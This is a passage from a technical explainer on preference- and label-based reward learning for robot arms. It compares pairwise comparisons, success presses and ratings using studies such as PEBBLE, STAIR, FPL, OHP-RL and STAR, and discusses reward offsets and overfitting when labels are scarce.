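4. The arm practises with soft actor-critic, which is *off-policy*, meaning that it can learn from actions chosen by earlier versions of the policy. After more practice, the process returns to the second step.

Suppose the first reward model gives hooking the drawer handle a reward of 0.1, and later comparisons raise this to 0.6. Without relabelling, thousands of stored steps would still have the old value, and the arm would learn from two contradictory rewards. Relabelling recalculates the reward for every stored step, so one new comparison can change them all.

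*STAIR* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2025) reran PEBBLE on Meta-World's Door Open task with different numbers of comparisons. A scripted teacher compared pairs of 50-step clips, 50 pairs at a time, and always chose the clip with the higher true reward. The last column below shows how long a person would take to make the same number of comparisons at four seconds each, about the speed of Christiano and colleagues' contractors.

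| Comparisons | PEBBLE's success rate | Time for a person |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20% | 33 minutes |
| 2,000 | 29% | 2.2 hours |
| 5,000 | 86% | 5.6 hours |
| 10,000 | 93% | 11.1 hours |

Each success rate is an average over five training runs, with standard deviations of up to 18 percentage points. An hour of comparisons was enough to train Christiano and colleagues' walking robots, but after an hour this arm would still fail most of the time, even with a teacher that never makes mistakes. Opening a drawer may be harder still, since Hejna and Sadigh report 25,000 comparisons for PEBBLE on that task.

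### What later methods have reached

Luan and colleagues' method, STAIR, changes which clips the teacher compares. In one Meta-World task, an arm trained with STAIR opened a door in 52% of attempts after 500 comparisons, 78% after 2,000 and 100% after 5,000. In another, sweeping a block into a hole, it succeeded in 91% of attempts after 10,000 comparisons. Hejna and Sadigh reduce the number of comparisons differently, by first training the reward model on related tasks.

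Katkuri and colleagues needed far fewer labels on some tasks, and got them from GPT-5.6 Luna. The model compared up to 728 pairs of still images per training run. The resulting policies succeeded in 89% of attempts at Drawer Open, 39% at Door Close and 38% at Button Press, compared with 86%, 100% and 88% for the paper's Oracle baseline. For the drawer task, GPT-5.6 Luna compared how far open the drawer was, which is nearly the goal itself, whereas the usual script compares clips by their total hand-written reward. The drawer result therefore doesn't mean that 728 comparisons can replace PEBBLE's 25,000.

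They also tried asking for a ranking of three, four or five pictures. A ranking of five implies ten pairwise comparisons but is less informative than that number suggests, because anyone who ranks A above B and B above C has already ranked A above C. The best ranking methods scored 89%, 54% and 45% on the three tasks, and no ranking size was best on all of them. With five training runs per method and standard errors as high as 22 percentage points, the apparent gains on the last two tasks could easily be chance.

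### The constant that comparisons can't reveal

Adding the same constant c to the reward of every step raises the total for each 50-step clip by 50c. The difference between any two clips stays the same, and so does every predicted choice. Comparisons between clips of equal length therefore can't determine c, however many the person makes. Christiano and colleagues also describe the position of the rewards as underdetermined.

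As in section 3, the constant matters only if attempts can differ in length. Suppose an attempt ends as soon as the drawer opens, and the arm can behave in one of two ways. It can open the drawer at step 100, earning an average of 0.2 per step, or it can hover near the handle for all 500 steps, earning 0.1 per step. Without discounting, the returns are:

| Constant added to every step | Chance of preferring a clip of opening | Return for opening | Return for hovering |
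|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | 99.3% | 40 | 150 |
| 0 | 99.3% | 20 | 50 |
| −0.15 | 99.3% | 5 | −25 |

The person clearly prefers opening the drawer, and all three reward functions predict this equally well. However, the first two train the arm to hover, because opening the drawer stops the reward, and only the last trains it to open the drawer. The learned behavior switches at a constant of −0.075, or about +0.08 with a discount factor of 0.99. Good-or-bad labels don't have this particular problem, because they fix the zero point.

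Christiano and colleagues shift the rewards so that they average zero. This determines the constant, but its value depends on what else the arm has been doing. Early in training, the arm may mostly move aimlessly and receive low rewards. If the average is −0.2, the shift adds 0.2 to every step, as in the first row of the table.

A more reliable solution is to make all attempts equally long. If the arm has to keep the drawer open until step 500, the constant adds the same amount to both returns. The arm then opens the drawer as long as the reward model rates an open drawer above a hovering gripper, which it can learn from comparisons. Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length attempts for a different reason. Ending an attempt whenever the robot falls over gives it information about the task, and they wanted such information to come only from human feedback.

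Comparing clips of different lengths would also determine the constant in theory. If one clip is ten steps longer, adding c to the reward for every step changes the difference between the totals by 10c. But this works only if the extra steps affect the person's choice in the same way they affect the totals. Someone who picks the longer clip because it shows the drawer opening doesn't mean to reward the extra steps themselves.

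### Clips from different stages of the task

Suppose one clip shows the arm approaching a window and the other shows it holding the window shut. A person who wants the window shut will pick the second clip. The robot can learn from her choice that a shut window is better than an open one, but not how to approach or push the window. Luan and colleagues call this *stage misalignment*. In an example from the window task, PEBBLE paired a clip in which the arm was still closing the window with one in which it had already closed it.

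To find out how people judge such pairs, the researchers themselves compared clips of about one second from well-trained policies, making 20 comparisons for each task. They tended to prefer the clip from later in an attempt. The test was small, and the researchers already knew the tasks. The result is also unsurprising, because the instructions asked which clip did more to achieve the goal. Still, it suggests that people often judge how far the task has progressed instead of how well the arm is moving.

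Ranking actions across the stages of a task can require many unnecessary comparisons. Suppose a drawer task has four stages (approaching, hooking, pulling and holding) and five possible actions in each. Ranking all 20 combinations of stage and action takes at least 62 comparisons, because each answer can at best halve the number of possible orders. But the arm only has to choose between actions in its current stage, so it is enough to rank the five actions separately within each stage, which takes at least 28 comparisons in total.

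If the person always prefers the later stage, comparisons across stages don't help rank the actions within a stage. Each combination of stage and action shares its stage with only 4 of the other 19, so about 21% of random pairs are useful. The arm would need roughly 130 random comparisons to get 28 useful ones. Luan and colleagues prove that the number of extra comparisons grows with the number of stages. Their proof assumes a separate reward for each combination, so it is only a rough guide to what happens with a neural network.

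STAIR tries to select pairs from the same stage without anyone having to define the stages. It learns a *temporal distance*, which measures how readily the current policy gets from one state x to another state y:

d(x, y) = log [ p(y | y) / p(y | x) ]

Here p(y | x) is the probability that an arm starting in x will be in y later, with distant times counting less. If the arm is ten times less likely to be in y after starting in x than after starting in y itself, the distance is log 10, or about 2.3. To compare two clips, STAIR averages four distances, from the start and end of one clip to the start and end of the other. It then scores each possible pair:

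score = (2 − stage difference) × (0.1 + uncertainty)

Uncertainty and stage difference both range from 0 to 1. Uncertainty is high when three separately trained reward models make different predictions about which clip the teacher will prefer. With an uncertainty of 0.5, a pair with a stage difference of 0.1 scores 1.14 and a pair with a difference of 0.9 scores 0.66. The second pair can still outscore the first if its uncertainty is high enough. At an uncertainty of 1, it scores 1.21. The teacher compares the pairs with the highest scores.

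The researchers then judged whether the two clips in each pair showed the same stage, without knowing which of the two algorithms had selected the pair. They made 50 judgements per task, and more of STAIR's pairs matched. However, they didn't train any policies on human choices between these pairs, so it is still unknown whether people answer more consistently when the stages match.

In the scripted experiments, STAIR's advantage over PEBBLE can't come from easier questions, because a script that adds up the true reward has no difficulty comparing an approach with a grasp. The advantage must come from more useful answers or from something else about the pairs STAIR selects. STAIR also did better than PEBBLE on simulated walking and running, which have no obvious stages. Luan and colleagues think STAIR creates a kind of curriculum there, first comparing clips that teach the robot not to fall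 and later clips that teach it to move faster. If so, some of the improvement on the door task may have the same cause.

### One choice, several qualities

Even when both clips show the same stage, the person may have several reasons for her choice. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an arm has to put toast on a plate. In one attempt, it picks up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic. In another, it uses a spatula but drops the toast. If the person judges by hygiene in half of such comparisons and by whether the toast reaches the plate in the other half, the two attempts win equally often. The reward model then scores them equally and learns nothing about either quality.

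In Freeform Preference Learning (FPL), a person watches two complete attempts side by side and names the qualities that matter, such as speed or hygiene. She then picks the better attempt for each quality. The reward model takes camera images and the name of a quality, and outputs a score for that quality. The model is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, summed over all the qualities she judged.

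The other methods in this section train the arm to maximise these scores, but FPL trains the policy to imitate all recorded attempts, good and bad, with each attempt's scores written into its instructions. For example, the instruction might be to put the toast on the plate with a speed of 0.5 and a hygiene of −2.1, where 0 is the average of the recorded attempts. After training, the user asks for high scores. The arm then makes new attempts, people compare them, and the process repeats.

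Torne and colleagues tested FPL on a physical Franka arm, with labels from real people and 20 test attempts per method. Filtered imitation copies the original demonstrations and any later attempts that succeeded. The single-preference method trains the same way as FPL, but people only say which attempt is better overall.

| Task | Filtered imitation | Single preference | FPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up a table | 65% | 77% | 94% |
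| Put toast on a plate | 30% | 10% | 70% |
| Fold shorts | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| Put a cube in the chosen bowl | 29% | 19% | 81% |
| Average | 37% | 34% | 75% |

The cube task exaggerates FPL's advantage because it tests whether the user can choose one of three bowls after training, and a policy with a single overall score cannot take that choice as input. Without this task, FPL still averages 73%, compared with 40% for filtered imitation and 39% for single preferences.

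FPL's advantage doesn't seem to come from having more labels. On the toast task, people compared 295 pairs of attempts and gave about five labels for each. Torne and colleagues collected 1,492 overall preferences so that the single-preference method had about as many. When it had only as many pairs as FPL, it averaged 33% over the four tasks, so the extra comparisons added just one percentage point. (For the shorts, matching the number of labels would have taken too long, so this method got fewer labels but more of people's time.)

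Separate judgements also make better use of the time people spend watching. Each label took about 1.85 times as long with single preferences as with FPL. At five labels per pair, FPL would still take a person about 2.7 times as long per pair, but the person would also learn to distinguish a clean failure from a dirty success.

People chose their own qualities for the toast task and gave 41 different descriptions, many of them synonyms. For the other three tasks, the paper lists qualities that the researchers fixed in advance, although elsewhere it says people chose their own for the shorts. Most of these results therefore support judging several qualities separately more clearly than they support letting people choose the qualities themselves.

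The advantage was also much smaller in one simulated task where an arm had to put two objects into the right boxes in the right order without dropping them. FPL succeeded in 84% of attempts and single preferences in 79%, a gap smaller than the standard error. When Torne and colleagues instead averaged FPL's scores into one number and used it to decide how closely to imitate each attempt, the success rate was only 18%. Good labels were not enough in this task, because success also depended heavily on how the policy used them.

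FPL doesn't determine how much each quality matters relative to the others. A person who judges hygiene and speed separately never has to say how much slower the arm may be to keep the toast clean. The user makes that decision later by choosing the target scores. The user can avoid the trade-off by asking for high scores on everything only if the arm can achieve them all at once.

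## Presses and pairwise preferences compared

Researchers often justify pairwise preferences by saying that people find it easier to compare two things than to judge one. The experiments behind this claim mostly compare preferences with numerical scores, which are much harder to give than a yes-or-no press. For a robot arm, the better choice depends largely on how often the attempts in the clips succeed. Comparisons are more useful when nearly every attempt fails or nearly every attempt succeeds, but only presses can show whether the task is done.

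### Is comparing really easier?

The usual argument has three premises:

- People make fewer mistakes when they compare two items than when they score each one.
- Comparing takes less time.
- The answers contain enough information, even though a comparison has two possible results and a score may have a hundred.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, and Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, examined all three with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They ran seven experiments with 100 workers each and randomly assigned each worker to score items or compare them. They converted the scores into comparisons so that they could measure errors in both the same way. For example, a worker who guessed that two people were 34 and 41 counted as having picked the second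 as older. Equal scores counted as half a mistake.

| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
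| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

(The last two tasks have no correct answers, so their figures show how often workers disagreed with each other.)

Comparing led to fewer errors than estimating in six of the seven tasks, although the difference was sometimes small. Shah and colleagues conclude that people compare in some more direct way than estimating both ages and subtracting, since subtraction could never give more information than the estimates contain.

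The time saving may not mean that each comparison was much faster than each estimate, because the times are for a whole task and the comparison version showed the same items in pairs. If each of the ten photographs in the age task appeared in one pair, workers made five comparisons in 31 seconds, or about 6 seconds each, while those who estimated ages took 7 seconds per photograph. Most of the saving in that task would then have come from answering fewer questions.

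Robot clips also take longer to look at than photographs. Watching two ten-second clips one after the other takes 20 seconds, while a press requires watching only one. Playing the clips side by side saves time, but the person has to follow two arms at once.

### How much noisier do scores have to be?

Fewer errors per answer don't guarantee a better final estimate, because each comparison contains less detail than a score. In Shah and colleagues' model of this trade-off, each item has a true quality between −B and B. A score is the item's quality plus random error with standard deviation σ_c. When someone compares two items, random error with standard deviation σ_o affects the difference in quality, and the person picks whichever item then seems better.

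Suppose people give n answers in total, spread evenly over d items. With scores, the average squared error per item is

σ_c² · d / n

With comparisons, Shah and colleagues prove that the best possible method has a worst-case error between

0.0008κ · σ_o² · d / n  and  (5/κ²) · σ_o² · d / n

Here κ is Φ(2B/σ_o) · (1 − Φ(2B/σ_o)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The factor d/n appears in every expression, so it cancels in the comparison. Whether scores or comparisons work better therefore depends on the two noise levels and the range of qualities, not on the number of items or answers. A designer who finds that comparisons work better on 20 clips can expect the same on 2,000 if the noise and the range of quality stay the same.

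The theorem is much less helpful for choosing a method. Since κ is at most 1/4, 5/κ² is at least 80, so comparisons are certain to be better only if scores are at least √80, or about nine, times as noisy. If σ_o equals B, scores must be about 100 times as noisy. Scores are certain to be better only if their noise is less than about 1/70 that of comparisons. Most real tasks probably lie between these limits.

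A standard large-sample approximation gives a more useful threshold. For many items of similar quality, the error with comparisons is about 0.79 · σ_o² · d/n, so comparisons are better if σ_o is less than about 1.13 times σ_c. But if two items differ in quality by twice σ_o, the result is predictable, and the comparison contains only about a fifth as much information as one between similar items. Predictable presses have the same problem (section 3).

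In three of their experiments, Shah and colleagues also estimated qualities from the answers of five workers at a time. Comparisons roughly halved the squared error for distances between cities, from 0.33 to 0.17 on a scale where the largest true value is 1. For spelling mistakes and piano notes, the two methods' errors were too close to tell which was better, but comparisons ordered the items more accurately in all three experiments. Order often matters more than exact numbers when an algorithm learns a reward, although trade-offs like the one between opening the drawer and hitting the cabinet in section 3 require both.

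They advise starting with a few items whose true values are known, having people score some and compare others, and measuring how noisy each kind of answer is. For a robot arm, the items could be clips with the drawer open by different amounts.

### A press compares a clip with a standard

None of those workers gave a yes-or-no label, but the formulas from sections 3 and 5 show how presses and comparisons are related. The probability of a "good" press for a clip with total reward R̂ is σ(R̂), and the probability that a person prefers clip 2 to clip 1 is σ(R̂₂ − R̂₁). A press is therefore mathematically the same as comparing the clip with an imaginary one whose total reward is 0, which represents the person's standard. The table shows what this means for three pairs of clips, with the second clip better by the same amount in each pair.

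| Totals | "Good" press, clip 1 | "Good" press, clip 2 | Presses favour clip 2 | Person prefers clip 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 and −4 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 88% |
| −1 and 1 | 27% | 73% | 53% | 88% |
| 4 and 6 | 98.2% | 99.8% | 1.8% | 88% |

The fourth column gives the chance that the person presses "bad" for clip 1 and "good" for clip 2. If both clips are clear failures, she nearly always presses "bad" twice, so her presses don't distinguish an arm that hooked the handle from one that never came near it. She can still see which attempt was better, so a single comparison usually puts the clips in the right order. The same applies to two clear successes, one smooth and one clumsy.

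This advantage exists only when the clips visibly differ. At the start of training, both may show an arm twitching in mid-air, so a person has little basis for preferring one or praising either. Participants in Hejna and Sadigh's study often saw two clips that looked identical. Comparisons help most when the arm makes partial progress but rarely finishes the task.

No number of comparisons can establish what counts as done. Suppose four clips end with the drawer open by 2, 5, 10 and 20 cm. A person can rank them perfectly, but the ranking doesn't show whether any of the drawers is open enough for her. If she presses "done" only for the last clip, her threshold must be between 10 and 20 cm. Without this information, the arm can't determine when to stop and move on to another task, and the designer can't measure a success rate.

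Comparisons determine the differences between clips' totals but leave unknown a constant added to all of them. A few presses may be enough to estimate that constant. For example, if comparisons have given three clips totals of −1, 1 and 3, and the person presses "bad" for the first two and "good" for the third, fitting the constant to her presses lowers all three totals by about 2. This assumes that the clips are equally long and that she judges quality the same way when comparing and pressing. If she prefers the clip with the smoother movement but presses "good" whenever the drawer is open, she is using two different rewards.

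### Tests with simulated robots

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, ran the broadest comparison. They simulated six types of feedback in ten environments:

- ratings of a clip from 1 to 10;
- comparisons between two clips;
- demonstrations of good behaviour;
- corrections, which replace a clip with a better one from the same starting point;
- descriptions, which give a value to a group of similar situations and actions;
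- comparisons between two such groups.

A script produced all the labels, using the true reward or robots that had already learned the task. For each type of feedback, the researchers used 10,000 clips of up to 50 steps, or 10,000 groups of situations and actions. They trained a reward model on the labels, then kept it fixed while a new robot learned from it.

Other types of feedback matched or outperformed comparisons across the environments, and descriptions generally did best. But the script calculated each description by averaging the true reward over a group of situations and actions. A person would have to assign a sensible number to each of 10,000 such groups, which is close to writing the reward function by hand. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions would be hard to collect from people.

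For a robot arm, the result for ratings is more relevant, but the experiment has three important limitations. Only one of the environments, Meta-World's Sweep Into task, involves manipulation. The clips also came from robots at many stages of training, so the ratings covered a wide range, whereas a person training an arm from scratch sees a long run of failures. Finally, Metz and colleagues simulated errors by perturbing the underlying reward and deriving both ratings and comparisons from the result. This gives both kinds of label a similar amount of noise by design, so the simulation can't show whether real people compare more reliably than they score, as Shah and colleagues found they do.

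Metz and colleagues also checked how closely each learned reward matched the true one. In tests on simulated walking, running and swimming robots, a closer match did not reliably mean better performance. A four-legged robot performed well below the experts even though its learned reward correlated highly with the true one, while a humanoid came close to expert performance with a much lower correlation. One possible reason is that some differences between rewards, such as the potential-based terms in section 3, don't affect the best policy. Conversely, a reward can be right for nearly every recorded step but wrong about a rare mistake that ruins the attempt. A designer choosing between presses and comparisons should therefore train an arm with each instead of just checking the reward models.

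In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained some simulated arms on scores and others on comparisons, using Meta-World's Button Press and Sweep Into tasks. One script scored whole attempts from 0 to 10 in proportion to their true return. Another compared pairs of 50-step clips for PEBBLE, the preference algorithm from section 5. The arms trained on scores performed at least as well as PEBBLE's, although PEBBLE received more than three times as many labels.

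The advantage of scores may be smaller than it seems, because the two kinds of label cover different amounts of footage. A score for a Button Press attempt covers 300 steps, while a comparison covers two clips of 50, or 100 steps in total. With more than three comparisons for every score, a person would have watched at least as much footage for PEBBLE and given more answers, so scores could still save some effort. Each method had only three training runs per task.

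Liu and colleagues also asked people to score Button Press attempts (the paper reports both two and four participants). The interface displayed four earlier attempts with their scores for reference, and people could revise those scores or skip an attempt. About 300 scores were enough to train a good policy. The test shows that people can provide usable scores, but it doesn't show that scoring is easier than comparing, because nobody gave comparisons.

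### Ratings with a few levels

A few ordered labels, such as "bad", "okay" and "good", offer more choices than a yes-or-no press but fewer than a ten-point score. *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White and colleagues, 2024) introduced a reward-learning method for such labels. According to Kharyal and colleagues, the method divides the range of possible returns into one interval per label and pulls the predicted return of every attempt towards the middle of its interval. All "bad" attempts therefore get similar predicted returns, even if some nearly succeeded.

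Kharyal and colleagues' method, R4, uses only the order of the labels. It takes one attempt from each rating level, predicts their returns, ranks them and calculates

loss = average of (predicted rank − rating)²

Suppose three attempts have ratings of 0, 1 and 2, and the reward model predicts returns of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5. The predicted ranks are 1, 0 and 2, and the loss is (1 + 1 + 0) / 3, or about 0.67. It would be zero if the first two were in the right order. An ordinary rank jumps when one return overtakes another, which gives the training algorithm no direction for adjusting the model. R4 therefore uses a smoothed version. Two "bad" attempts can have quite different returns, as long as both are below the "okay" ones.

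In tests with scripted labels on six simulated walking, running and standing tasks, R4 learned significantly faster than all the other methods on three and reached higher final returns on four. The other methods included White and colleagues' method, PEBBLE and two other preference algorithms. Each method received the same number of labels, so a person labeling for the preference algorithms would have had to watch twice as many clips. None of the tasks involved manipulation.

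The script also changed its rating scale during training, starting with several levels for poor attempts and merging them once the robot improved. Rating how badly each attempt failed is another way a person can help the robot learn from failures, instead of comparing two failed attempts.

Kharyal and colleagues also had eight people rate clips of a simulated reaching arm, a hopping robot or both, with 100 ratings per robot. Participants chose how many rating levels to use, and all chose between 4 and 12, so none used just "good" and "bad". They reported an average workload of 2.05 on a scale from 1 (low) to 7 (high). Nobody in the study compared clips, so this doesn't show whether rating or comparing is less work. However, Kharyal and colleagues report that people in White and colleagues' study found ratings less mentally demanding than preferences, contrary to the usual argument.

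### Missing: a direct test of yes-or-no labels

All these experiments used finer labels than a press. A ten-point rating can contain up to 3.3 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for a press. Converting Metz and colleagues' ratings to yes-or-no labels, with everything above 5 counted as "good", would give clips rated 1 and 5 the same label. Presses would therefore probably produce worse results than ratings did, at least with a scripted teacher. With real people, using presses may lose less information, since some of the differences between their scores are noise.

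The experiments by Torne and colleagues in section 5 come closer to testing yes-or-no labels on a physical arm. Filtered imitation, which relies on success labels, did about as well there as learning from people's overall preferences, but the two methods also trained their policies differently. To separate the effect of the labels from that of the algorithm, researchers would need to have the same people give presses and comparisons for the same clips, and then train the same kind of policy from both.

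### What a success label leaves out

When an arm has to press a desk bell, a success label records whether it did so, but not how it approached the bell. Approaching from above is safe, but approaching from the side can tip the bell over. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this task on a physical Franka arm. A classifier supplied a reward of 1 for success, as in section 4, and a person could take over the arm with a SpaceMouse.

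Mo and colleagues treat each takeover as a preference. If the arm proposes to move sideways and the person steers it downwards instead, the algorithm records that she prefers her action to the arm's in that situation. It then adds the following term to the policy's training loss:

β × (distance to the person's action − distance to the rejected action)

The distances are measured from the action that the current policy would take, so reducing this term moves the policy towards the person's action and away from the rejected one. The weight β depends on the situation. During training, its target is

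σ(value of the person's action − value of the policy's action)

where each value is the algorithm's estimate of future success reward. If the person's action is worth 2 more than the policy's, β should be 0.88. If they are worth the same, it should be 0.5, and if the policy's action is worth 2 more, only 0.12. Once the arm has found something that seems to work better than the person's correction, the correction therefore has less influence.

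Mo and colleagues compared OHP-RL with HIL-SERL, the system from section 4 that learns from success labels and corrections without treating the corrections as preferences. They also tested SILRI, which trains the policy to imitate the corrections. The success rates below are for the trained arm working without human help.

| Task | HIL-SERL | SILRI | OHP-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a bell | 98% | 100% | 100% |
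| Push a ball | 36% | 46% | 70% |
| Move a sandbag | 16% | 66% | 68% |

For the bell, the success rates are nearly identical, but they don't measure how the arm moved. Mo and colleagues report that without the preference term, the arm tended to rush towards the bell and often moved sideways near it. They show example paths but don't count how often this happened. The advantage on the other two tasks is easier to measure. For the sandbag, though, imitation did almost as well as preferences, so HIL-SERL's low score there doesn't prove that the algorithm has to treat corrections as preferences.

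A second experiment with the sandbag shows more clearly how a preference differs from a demonstration. The person steered the arm only away from danger, and no longer towards the right path. SILRI's success rate fell from 66% to 30%, while OHP-RL's fell from 68% to 52%. An arm that imitates the person copies the retreat as though it were part of the task. OHP-RL also moves towards the person's action, but it can give less weight to a correction that doesn't lead to success.

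OHP-RL still relies on the success label as well as the preferences. When Mo and colleagues removed the part of the policy's training that pursued the success reward, the arm pressed the bell in only 34% of attempts. The weight β also depends on that reward. In the bell task, β was highest close to the bell, where an approach from the side is most likely to fail, so the person's preference matched what the success label rewarded. But if the person disliked a movement that succeeds sooner, such as brushing against the cabinet on the way to the drawer, the arm's estimates would favour that movement, and β would fall just when her preference was the only signal against it. OHP-RL therefore seems better suited to preferences that also help the arm succeed than to requirements the success label ignores.

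All three algorithms received success labels and corrections, so these results also aren't a comparison between two buttons. A correction contains far more information than a choice between two clips, because the person shows the arm an action she considers better.

### Turning success labels into preferences

An algorithm designed for comparisons can also learn from success labels. If a person labels one attempt "done" and another "not done", the algorithm can assume that she prefers the first and use the Bradley-Terry loss:

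loss = −log σ(R̂_success − R̂_failure)

With k successes and m failures, there are k × m pairs of one success and one failure. Fifty labels with 10 successes give 10 × 40 = 400 pairs. With only one success they give 49, and with no successes they give none, so this method can't help an arm that always fails.

The 400 pairs also contain much less information than 400 separate comparisons, because they all come from 50 presses, which contain at most 36 bits when a fifth of the labels are "done". A single mistake can also affect many pairs. If someone accidentally labels one of the 40 failures "done", the resulting pairs rank it above each of the other 39.

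Labeling two failures as tied would push their predicted totals together, which would undo any distinction between a failure that hooked the handle and one that missed it. Leaving such pairs out is safer because the model can then rank the failures by their similarity to successes. R4 does much the same if it has only two rating levels, since it compares one success with one failure at a time and ignores differences within each group.

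Liu and colleagues convert their scores in a similar way, but a score also separates many of the failures from each other. Three hundred scores give up to 44,850 pairs. To allow for mistakes, the algorithm is less certain about the order when two scores are close:

probability that the higher-scored attempt is better = 1 − 1 / (2 × (difference + 2)²)

A difference of eight points gives 99.5%, and half a point gives 92%. With this formula, the probabilities never fall below 87.5%, although the paper describes them as approaching 50% for similar scores. The algorithm also often selects one attempt in each pair with a probability proportional to the cube of its score. An attempt scoring 8 is then 64 times as likely to be selected as one scoring 2, so the reward model is trained on comparisons between good attempts and many different worse ones. Yes-or-no labels allow neither refinement, because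 every success has the same score.

Pairs of whole attempts work best if both attempts are equally long. Suppose successful attempts stop at step 100 and failed ones continue to step 500. A reward model that gives −0.01 for every step, whatever the arm does, predicts totals of −1 and −5, and so a 98% chance that the success is better, without having learned anything about drawers. This reward favors finishing early but gives the arm no guidance on how to do so. Recording successful attempts until step 500 removes this shortcut.

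Pairing attempts that begin the same way also helps, because the adjustments to the shared part cancel out, as they do for the pairs of clips in section 5.

The conversion discards the person's standard for success, because comparisons don't record it. An algorithm that must detect when the task is done should also train on the original labels, either with the cross-entropy loss from section 3 or with a separate success classifier.

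## What happens when labels are few

A reward model fitted to 50 or 100 labels can match them all and still be wrong about most of what an arm might do. The arm then learns behaviors that the model scores too highly. Researchers have tried to prevent this by limiting the model's confidence, training it on other data first, and choosing more carefully when to ask for a label. The studies below tested these remedies mostly with comparisons from scripted teachers, and never with yes-or-no presses on a robot arm, so we can only infer how well the remedies would work with presses.

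### Why labels run short

People who train a robot with a button tend to press often at first and rarely later (section 2). Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012), in *How humans teach agents*, expected teachers to cut back sharply once the learner was doing reasonably well. In their study, students trained TAMER agents to play Tetris, using one key for positive feedback and another for negative. In one experiment, 27 students knew they were teaching, while 30 believed they were criticising a recording. Both groups pressed about as often, and their agents learned about as well.

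The agent's own behaviour had more effect. In a second experiment, some agents responded to a drop in feedback by choosing moves they rated as worse. Their trainers gave feedback more often overall, but it was unclear whether the agents played better as a result. This method would be hard to recommend for a physical arm, which can break things if it deliberately chooses worse moves.

A decline in pressing is a problem only if the arm still has more to learn. As the arm improves, it can reach new situations that the early presses didn't cover.

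Each label also takes more time than the judgement itself, because the arm has to practise between questions. When Hejna and Sadigh collected labels from a real person, she trained four simulated policies at once, so she could answer questions about one while the others practised. Even so, 256 comparisons for closing a window took about 45 minutes and 400 for closing a door took about an hour, or roughly 10 seconds per comparison. A physical arm can't practise faster than real time, and few laboratories have four available.

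### From a few labels to the wrong behaviour

Suppose a person compares 50 pairs of clips of an arm learning to open a drawer near the table top. In every pair, the gripper is both closer to the handle and lower in the clip she prefers. All 50 answers fit a reward for being close to the handle, but they also fit a reward for being low. One more comparison could separate the two if it included a clip in which the gripper is low but far from the handle. Without it, which reward the network learns depends on its starting weights and other chance details of training.

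A neural network can represent many such alternatives. Hejna and Sadigh's reward model has three layers of 256 units and about 140,000 adjustable weights for a Meta-World task, while 50 comparisons contain at most 50 bits of information. Training also keeps widening the gap between the total rewards predicted for the two segments in a comparison, as it does with consistent good-or-bad labels (section 3), so a model that has learned to reward height makes very confident predictions based on height.

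When the arm starts to practise, both rewards lead it towards the handle, so nothing looks wrong. But the reward for being low keeps rising below the handle, so the arm ends up pressing its gripper against the table, a position that none of the labelled clips show. This is the counterpart of classifier exploitation in section 4.

Reinforcement learning makes the error worse when it estimates future reward. Suppose ten possible movements all have a true reward of 0.5, and the model's errors are random with a standard deviation of 0.2. The arm picks the movement with the highest predicted reward, which is about 0.81 on average. If this happens at every step of a long attempt, with a discount factor of 0.99, the estimated return is about 81 when the true figure is 50. An arm that received the true reward would try the movement, get 0.5 and lower its estimate. Here the reward comes from the same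 faulty model, so trying the movement returns about 0.81 again and the estimate stays too high.

New labels could correct the model if they cover the new behaviour. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the range of behaviour in the labelled clips determines how reliable a reward model is, and that methods for reducing the number of labels needed have neglected it. According to *PB²* (2025), a single policy often settles early on one way of behaving, so its clips become more alike and each new comparison adds less variety than the last.

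### Making the model less confident

Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STAR*, address the two halves of this failure separately. The first remedy changes the labels slightly. Instead of telling the reward model that the person prefers the first clip with a probability of 1, the algorithm uses 1 − ε. The loss is then smallest when the gap between the two totals is

log((1 − ε) / ε)

which is 4.6 for ε = 0.01 and 2.2 for ε = 0.1. A larger gap now increases the loss, so the model has no reason to become ever more certain.

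The second remedy adds a separate, conservative estimate of future reward, based only on actions the robot has tried. The algorithm penalises the policy for straying far from the actions that score best under this estimate. Bai and colleagues prove, for problems small enough to write out as a table, that the conservative estimate is never higher than the ordinary one, and that the two are equal once the robot has tried every action in every state.

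They removed each remedy in turn and measured the success rate with a scripted teacher:

| Task | Comparisons | Both remedies | Without changed labels | Without restrained policy | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window Open | 100 | 65% | 50% | 41% | 10% |
| Sweep Into | 4,000 | 81% | 60% | 51% | 42% |

On the window task, most of what the arm learned came from the remedies. They also nearly doubled the success rate on Sweep Into, so they are still useful with 4,000 comparisons. But the best ε tended to be smaller on tasks with more labels, which is consistent with overfitting becoming less severe as labels accumulate.

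These success rates show that the remedies help, but they don't prove that overfitting caused the trouble. Bai and colleagues have more direct evidence that it did: without the changed labels, the learned reward strayed further from the true one during attempts to open the window. On a simulated running robot, two earlier methods overestimated future reward by 32% and 25%, compared with 7% for STAR. Comparisons don't fix the zero point of a reward (section 5), so part of these percentages could reflect an offset in the learned reward rather than mistakes about which actions are good.

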